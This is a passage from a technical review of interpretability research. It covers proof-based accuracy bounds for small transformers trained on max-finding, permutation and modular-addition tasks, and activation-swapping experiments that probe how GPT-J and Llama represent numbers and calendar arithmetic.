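Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Four numbers was the longest input for which brute force was feasible, with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible combinations. The networks have one attention head and no neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

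The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies. The last column counts the numbers a verifier must still read from the network because the explanation does not supply them.

| Strategy | Operations | Average bound | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also avoid looping over three numbers at once | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
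| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The second strategy works because attention takes averages. If the network is right on every input made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on inputs that mix several of the others. The strategy reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five points.

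The last two strategies use the same explanation and take about the same time, but one gives a bound twice as high as the other. Suppose a logit is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 5, one part is -10 and the other is +10. Otherwise both are zero. The sum is always zero, but a verifier that takes the worst value of each part separately gets -10. The better strategy first moves the average of one part into the other, which in this example gives the exact answer. A bound therefore depends on the researcher's skill with inequalities as well as on the explanation.

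The quality of the explanation affects the bound even when the method stays the same. Several strategies assume that the head's attention scores follow a single pattern, and their bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely. The strategy with the clearest trend had an R² of 0.41.

### The verifier for permutations

Wu and colleagues built a verifier for their ρ-set account. The explanation labels each neuron with an irrep, a ρ-set and the directions the neuron uses. The verifier works in four steps.

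1. It checks that the matrices do permute the proposed vectors, and builds an idealized network whose weights follow the formula exactly.
2. It computes the idealized network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
3. For each input pair, it computes an upper limit on the gap, which is how much of that lead the real network could lose. The gap is the largest possible error in any wrong answer's logit plus the possible shortfall in the right answer's.
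4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds the gap. The real network must answer these correctly.

For example, suppose the idealized network's margin is 20, and the real network's logit is at most 3 lower for the right answer and at most 4 higher for any wrong one. The gap is then 7, which is smaller than the margin, so the real network is right. A wrong explanation cannot inflate the accuracy bound, because its idealized network would differ from the real one and the gap would be large.

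Step 2 takes only one run of the idealized network. Its logits are bi-equivariant, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs.

Step 3 saves time by not computing logits. The two networks can differ in their output weights, neuron activations and bias. The first two differences affect a logit through a sum of products over the 128 neurons, and such a sum cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the verifier needs only a few lengths for each pair instead of 120 logits. This takes on the order of 128 × 120², or 1.8 million, multiplications, compared with 221 million for brute force.

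The shortcut overstates the gap because it assumes that the errors line up perfectly with the output weights of some answer. If the errors pointed in random directions, the largest true error among the 120 answers would be about a quarter of the limit.

### Results for permutations of five objects

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. This speedup is much smaller than the 120-fold difference in multiplication counts, which ignore constant factors. The verifier's time also excludes the search for the explanation. The clustering of the vectors was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. Picking the highest bound is legitimate because each bound is valid on its own.

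| Networks | Number | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 50.4% |
| Fit the ρ-set account | 55 | 91.7% |
| Do not fit it | 45 | About 0% |

The last average follows from the other two. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, all of which must be among the 55 that fit the account. The other ten that fit had weaker bounds, which must average between 54% and 77% because the average for all 55 is 91.7%.

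In the 45 networks that don't fit, a varying direction p or missing pairs of vectors invalidate the argument that one run can stand for all 14,400. Wu and colleagues have partial ideas about what these networks do instead. When p varies, its values still lie in a two-dimensional plane. When pairs are missing, the network might be approximating the full sum over pairs with fewer terms, as the neurons in modular addition approximate an integral.

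The verifier also gave non-vacuous bounds for some networks trained on S4 and A5. It gave no useful bounds on cross-entropy loss, which is harder to bound because it depends on the size of the correct answer's lead. If the idealized margin is 20 and the gap is 15, the network is certainly right, but the remaining lead of 5 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.59. A lead of 20 would give a loss of about 2.5 × 10^-7.

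### Why the earlier accounts gave no useful bound

Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account, and its lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. The verifier's idealized networks had positive margins, but the gap between the idealized and real networks was larger than those margins.

The verifier has to assume the worst case wherever the coset explanation leaves a detail unspecified. For example, the explanation doesn't specify how strongly a neuron fires when the product is outside its coset. In the example for H_1 and H_5, a neuron and its mirror together output between 2 and 8 for such products, but the verifier can rely on only 2. A bias would widen the gap further, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one for this test, but the bounds were still vacuous.

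They also prove that a network matching the coset account would be perfectly accurate if it met some further conditions, such as each neuron giving the same output weight to every answer outside its coset. Their trained networks are far from meeting these conditions. The account therefore describes a possible algorithm, but not precisely enough to show that these networks use it.

The representation account of Chughtai and colleagues treats the ReLU step as a black box, so a verifier would have to run the neurons on every pair of inputs, as brute force does. Wu and colleagues report that neither earlier explanation alone gave them a non-vacuous bound without resorting to brute force.

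### Error bounds for the neurons in modular addition

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the neurons of their network for addition modulo 59. In their account, the neurons of each frequency together estimate an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. They wanted to bound the error of this estimate for all inputs without running the network on them.

The curve that the rectangles approximate has a slope of at most 2, whatever a, b and c are. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, so at a distance x from that phase the rectangle and the curve differ by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum differences over all the rectangles bounds the total error for every input at once, and requires only each neuron's phase and the width of its rectangle. A second term in the bound covers the small mismatch between each neuron's output phase and twice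 its input phase.

This calculation takes one pass over the 512 neurons, while running the layer on all 3,481 input pairs would take about 228 million multiplications. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the integral's average size, so a bound below 100% means the approximation is more accurate than replacing the integral with zero.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
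| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The limits are 10 to 16 times as large as the actual errors. At frequency 12, the rectangles account for about 54 of the 70 points, and the phase mismatch accounts for the rest. If the roughly 116 phases at that frequency were evenly spaced and each rectangle were centred on its phase, the rectangles would account for only about 10 points. In the trained network, the phases are unevenly spaced and the widths vary, so rectangles laid end to end drift away from the phases that set their heights. An excess of rectangles in one place partly cancels a shortage nearby, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect quickly.

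The method also worked for other random initializations. Among the 100 networks whose neurons had matching input and output frequencies, the actual error was below 10% in 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency. For these, the median error bound from the rectangles alone was 47% of the integral's average size.

These figures are evidence that the integral describes the neurons, because they limit the neurons' error without running them. They are weaker than a bound on accuracy, and do not prove that the network adds correctly. They cover only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, leaving out the linear half, the neurons' biases and the connections that bypass the neurons. Even if those parts were exact, the limits would be too loose. If the four waves had equal weight, the right answer's logit would lead the closest wrong one by about 2.8 when a equals b, on a scale where each wave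 has a height of 4/3, but the four limits together would allow that lead to shrink by up to 3.7.

### What a failed bound means

An ablation sets the unexplained part of a network to zero or to its average, while a proof allows that part to take whatever value hurts the network's performance most on each input. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". Removing noise lowered the main network's loss, but a proof has to account for the worst effect such noise could have.

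This makes a high bound strong evidence for an explanation. The coset account passed its interventions, but the verifier built on it gave only a vacuous bound on accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two tests complement each other, because an intervention that contradicts an explanation can be strong evidence against it, while a tight bound is strong support. They consider a matching intervention only weak support and a vacuous bound only weak evidence against.

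A true explanation can fail to give a useful accuracy bound because the possible errors in its approximations add up. In the networks that pick the largest number, several matrices multiply together to produce the attention scores, and a simple approximation of each matrix has a small error. The actual error in the product is also small, but a proof that allows for the worst combination of errors gives an error limit that is orders of magnitude too high, which makes the accuracy bound trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this, but it takes the time that the proof was meant to save.

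The problem should get worse with depth. If each factor in a product is off by up to 10%, the product can be off by 33% with three factors and 159% with ten. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel across layers, and they suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

The choice of inequality alone can make a bound look like a failure. For one simplification of their networks, Gross and colleagues got an average bound of 0.0003% with one method of limiting the error and 63.3% with another. A vacuous bound is therefore a reason to inspect the network. In the S5 networks, inspection found a real defect in all 45 cases where the average bound was close to zero, but neither defect in the ten networks with intermediate bounds.

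Even a tight bound does not show that an explanation is the only correct one. Brute force gives the tightest possible bound without any explanation. For the S5 networks, a high bound is evidence about the neurons as well as the answers, because the verifier compares the real weights and activations with idealized ones. But the coset, irrep and ρ-set descriptions all fit the same idealized weights, so the proof does not show which description is correct.

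A proof of accuracy also covers only the states that real inputs produce, so it does not guarantee what the network will answer after a researcher swaps S_35 alone.

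## Swapping internal values between inputs, in small networks and language models

No published study seems to have swapped S_35, or any other single frequency, between two inputs of a small modular-addition network. Three queries of one preprint archive on 4 December 2026 found none, but a search this brief could have missed one. In a 2025 summary of the field, McCracken and colleagues described the Fourier multiplication algorithm as validated through ablations.

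The same queries found no use of causal scrubbing on these networks, but they did not include the method's name. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher states which inputs should share an internal value, then replaces the value on one input with the value from another in the same group. If S_14 depends only on the sum, the network should answer 100 + 30 equally well when its S_14 is replaced with the value from any of the 113 pairs that add up to 17 modulo 113.

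### The nearest tests in small networks

Yang (2026) came closest to the missing swap in *Where Grokking Happens*. Yang trained twelve two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and gave every input a donor, another input from the same training or test set. Yang then replaced parts of the network's activity on each input with its activity on the donor, including the waves at five frequencies in the output of the first attention layer. Every input was a donor exactly once, so each replacement was a value the network normally produces.

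Yang measured the network's performance just before and just after it generalized, in bits of improvement over a uniform guess on the right answer. Between the two measurements, the contribution of the five frequencies grew by 0.42 bits per unseen pair more than it did in control networks, which had about a third of the training data and never generalized. The difference was positive in all twelve networks and made up 67% of the attention layer's growth when measured by swapping. That share rose to 79% when Yang replaced the waves with their average and 92% when he set them to zero, so deletion made the waves look more important than swapping did.

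But Yang scored only the original answer, so the scores measure how much support for it fell but not whether that support moved to the donor's answer, as the causal model predicts. The experiment also treated the five frequencies as a group. It was therefore an ablation with realistic replacement values and did not test the frequency model's predictions.

To find where the waves take effect, Yang removed them from the first attention layer in twelve other networks, which raised the loss by 2.77 bits per unseen pair. Yang then restored later parts of the network, in every combination, to their activity in the unedited run. The second layer's neurons accounted for 2.64 of the 2.77 bits. Yang cautions that this shows where the effect occurs but not what operation the neurons perform.

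*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) shows why a swap should target the proposed variable and not just the layer that contains it. Its networks track a state as they read a sequence. The researchers copied activations between pairs of inputs that differed by a controlled change in a count, which should change one coordinate of the state. Copying attention keys and values in the third layer left the other two coordinates correct in every case. But the single linear component thought to hold the count accounted for only a small fraction of the predicted effect.

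In the main network, the result of a swap would also depend on where it was made. Only W_L follows the neurons, so swapping their activity along u_35 and v_35 between inputs would match the frequency model about as well as the existing fits do.

A swap before the neurons would be a harder test, because the neurons' clipping comes after it. For 100 + 30, a researcher could replace the frequency-35 wave in the embedding of 100 with the wave of 108 and leave the other frequencies alone. Since 108 + 30 leaves a remainder of 25, the algorithm predicts the same logits as swapping in S_35 from a pair that sums to 25. The network would have to produce those logits through its attention heads and neurons. Head 0 uses frequency 35 to set its attention weights, but the head carries almost no other frequency, so the other four waves should barely change.

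### Ordinary addition in language models

Ordinary addition does not involve taking a remainder, so waves alone are less obviously suited to it. A wave with a period of 10 gives the last digit of a sum but cannot distinguish 108 from 118.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. They removed waves from the outputs of its attention and MLP layers, classing waves with periods of about 10 or less as high-frequency. The intact model's accuracy was 99.7%, and the table shows accuracy after each removal.

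| Layers edited | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors are consistent with the MLP layers using low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer and the attention layers using high frequencies to get the last digit. Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. These experiments only removed waves, so they show that both kinds matter, but not that inserting the waves of another number would produce that number's answer.

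In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) inserted the waves of another number. They studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers below 100. They propose that the models represent a number as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line, along which the position increases with the number, and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

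To test this in GPT-J, they ran the model on a prompt such as a' + b and replaced its internal state at the first number with the helix value for a. They measured the average rise in the logit of a + b over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. For comparison, they also inserted the model's real state for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table shows the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real state.

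| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a - 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x - a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does better than the principal components, which are chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, and the circles alone do nearly as well as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no such effect, so the result depends on their order. On three of the other tasks, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the model stores something about numbers that the helix misses. On the only modular task, even the real state raises the logit by just 0.98, compared with 8.34 for addition,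 so the result provides little evidence about modular arithmetic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum a + b fits the model's state at the last position of the prompt better than 27 principal components do. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for a and b to that position, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers produce the answer from it.

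This supports the claim that circles carry the sum. The evidence that the model combines them as the Clock does is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the angle-addition step, and networks that fold a sum of waves also produce waves in a + b. The intervention also replaced the whole state with the helix for one number, so the circles always agreed. Testing the frequencies separately would require inserting the period-10 circle of one number with the other circles of another.

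### Llama and the months of the year

The waves in these models have periods suited to decimal numbers, but months, weekdays and hours follow other cycles. Earlier research had found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. A model might therefore find the month six months after August by rotating around a 12-step circle, much as a small network uses rotation to add modulo 113.

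Feucht and colleagues tested this guess on Llama-3.1-8B against another hypothesis, which they express as a causal model. In that causal model, August becomes 8, adding the offset 6 gives S = 14, and a later step takes the remainder after division by 12 and converts it to February. If the guess is right and Llama moves around a 12-step circle, it never represents 14, and sums of 2 and 14 produce the same internal state.

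They began with distributed alignment search at the last position of the prompt, using a simpler causal model without S. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in layer 18 on pairs held out from the search. They intervened on the two inputs before that layer's neurons and on the result after them.

| Task | Starting concept | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
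| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Accuracy for swapping the starting month drops by about 80 points after the layer-18 neurons, so these neurons seem to combine the inputs. In ordinary addition, the inputs are harder to separate even before these neurons. But we can't use these accuracies to choose between the hypotheses, because both include a starting month, an offset and a resulting month.

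Feucht and colleagues swapped values between tasks. They copied the values in the subspace that encodes the result from a cyclic question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the other way round.

| Observation | Turning a 12-step circle predicts | Decimal addition predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State for "six months after August" copied into an addition prompt | 2 or a month | 14 | The predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases; never a month |
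| States for sums 3 and 15, both March | Same number | Different numbers | Different numbers |
| State for 6 + 8 copied into a question about months | No definite answer | February | Predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly |
| Normal accuracy when the sum is at most 12, and above 12 | Equal | Possibly lower above 12 | 100% and 55% |

The second row is the strongest evidence, because a variable that holds only the remainder cannot distinguish 3 from 15. The model also failed on some questions after adding correctly. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it computed 30 but gave the wrong month. On the months questions it got wrong, the copied state revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

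The swaps are less convincing for weekdays. To explain the results, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that the model represents Monday as 5, but their steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings after seeing results and say they do not understand how the model numbers weekdays.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of weekdays at the position of the input word. At the last position, the circle for the answer did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already computed the sum. The model therefore stores weekdays on a circle but does not add on it. The months have twelve positions on their circle, but the waves that carry the sum have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

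The model still uses waves to add. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, fall into groups that each have one of these periods. Setting them to zero lowers accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these neurons gives 86%. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected from losing a period-2 wave.

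Unlike the main network's neurons, each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first passes through a smooth curve. In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting concept, a, and another that depends mainly on the offset, b. These neurons directly multiply a function of a by a function of b, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. In ordinary addition, however, both sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

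### States that no input produces

Changing only part of a network's internal state can create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, the number 100 sits at (-0.768, 0.640) on the frequency-14 circle and 30 sits at (-0.207, -0.978). Copying only the cosine from 30 into 100 gives (-0.207, 0.640), about two-thirds of the way from the centre to the circle. No number occupies that point, so the network's response there is weak evidence of how it adds numbers.

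*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem. It treats a single neuron as a one-dimensional subspace, so the same concern applies to swaps of neurons and of rotated directions. The displacement has no effect if later layers ignore its direction. But if it activates neurons that would normally be off, the network may give the predicted answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, or fail even though the causal model is right.

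The studies above differ in how far they move a model from the states it produces on its own. Yang takes real values from a donor input, but notes that combining them with the recipient's activity still makes hybrid states. Kantamneni and Tegmark insert a fitted curve and discard the rest of the state. Feucht and colleagues go furthest when they steer the model towards a chosen sum, because they multiply the radius of each circle by ten. Steering works well on average, but it largely fails on some prompts, including "three months after January". They suggest that the waves in layer 18 do not fully control what later layers do. Their swaps between tasks are better evidence than the steering because they copy values that the model really produced.

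One control is to make swaps that should change nothing. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* checked that putting an activation's own value back left the prediction unchanged. A stricter control for modular addition would copy S_35 from another input pair with the same sum. If that makes the answer worse, either S_35 depends on more than the sum or the swap itself is disruptive.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

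Even if researchers use only natural states, the way they translate network states into an algorithm's variables can still be a problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that an unrestricted translation can align a network with almost any algorithm.

An absurd but always correct algorithm for adding a and b modulo 113 could set P to 1 if a is odd and 0 if a is even, store Q = a + b + P, and answer Q - P. For (100, 30), P is 0 and Q is 17. Copying in P from a pair whose first number is odd, while keeping Q at 17, should change the answer to 17 - 1 = 16.

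Suppose the map can be any function, such as a table that lists every state of the network with its values of P and Q. To carry out the swap, the researcher looks up a state with P = 1 and Q = 17. The pair (1, 15) produces one, since 1 is odd and 1 + 15 + 1 = 17. The network in that state answers 16, as predicted. Every swap of this kind succeeds if the network can add, and every inserted state is one that a real input produces. Because the table supplies the values of P and Q, this success doesn't show whether the network computes P.

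A linear map at the neurons could not pass this test. If the copied directions hold only P, then W_L turns the swap into the same change in the logits for every sum. To lower every answer by one, that change would have to raise the logit for 16 more than the logit for 17, 15 more than 16, and so on, which is impossible because the 113 answers form a cycle.

Restricting the maps to rotations, as Geiger and colleagues do, therefore makes the test informative, but a rotation can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. One example is the angle of a number on its circle, which is not a weighted sum of the cosine and sine. For modular addition, researchers can avoid this problem by using the pair (cosine, sine) as the variable, as S_k does. When a network's encoding is unknown, they cannot know in advance how flexible the map should be.

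Even when the search is limited to rotations, choosing an 8-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096-dimensional state means setting 32,704 numbers. Feucht and colleagues fitted these subspaces on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested them on 512 other pairs, but they drew both sets from the roughly 70 of 98 weekday prompts that Llama answers correctly, so the test pairs reused prompts from the fitting pairs. The search failed at other layers with the same amount of freedom, which is evidence against a pure artefact. The swaps between months and ordinary addition are stronger evidence, because they fitted each subspace on one task alone and the combined subspace still carried sums from one task to the other.
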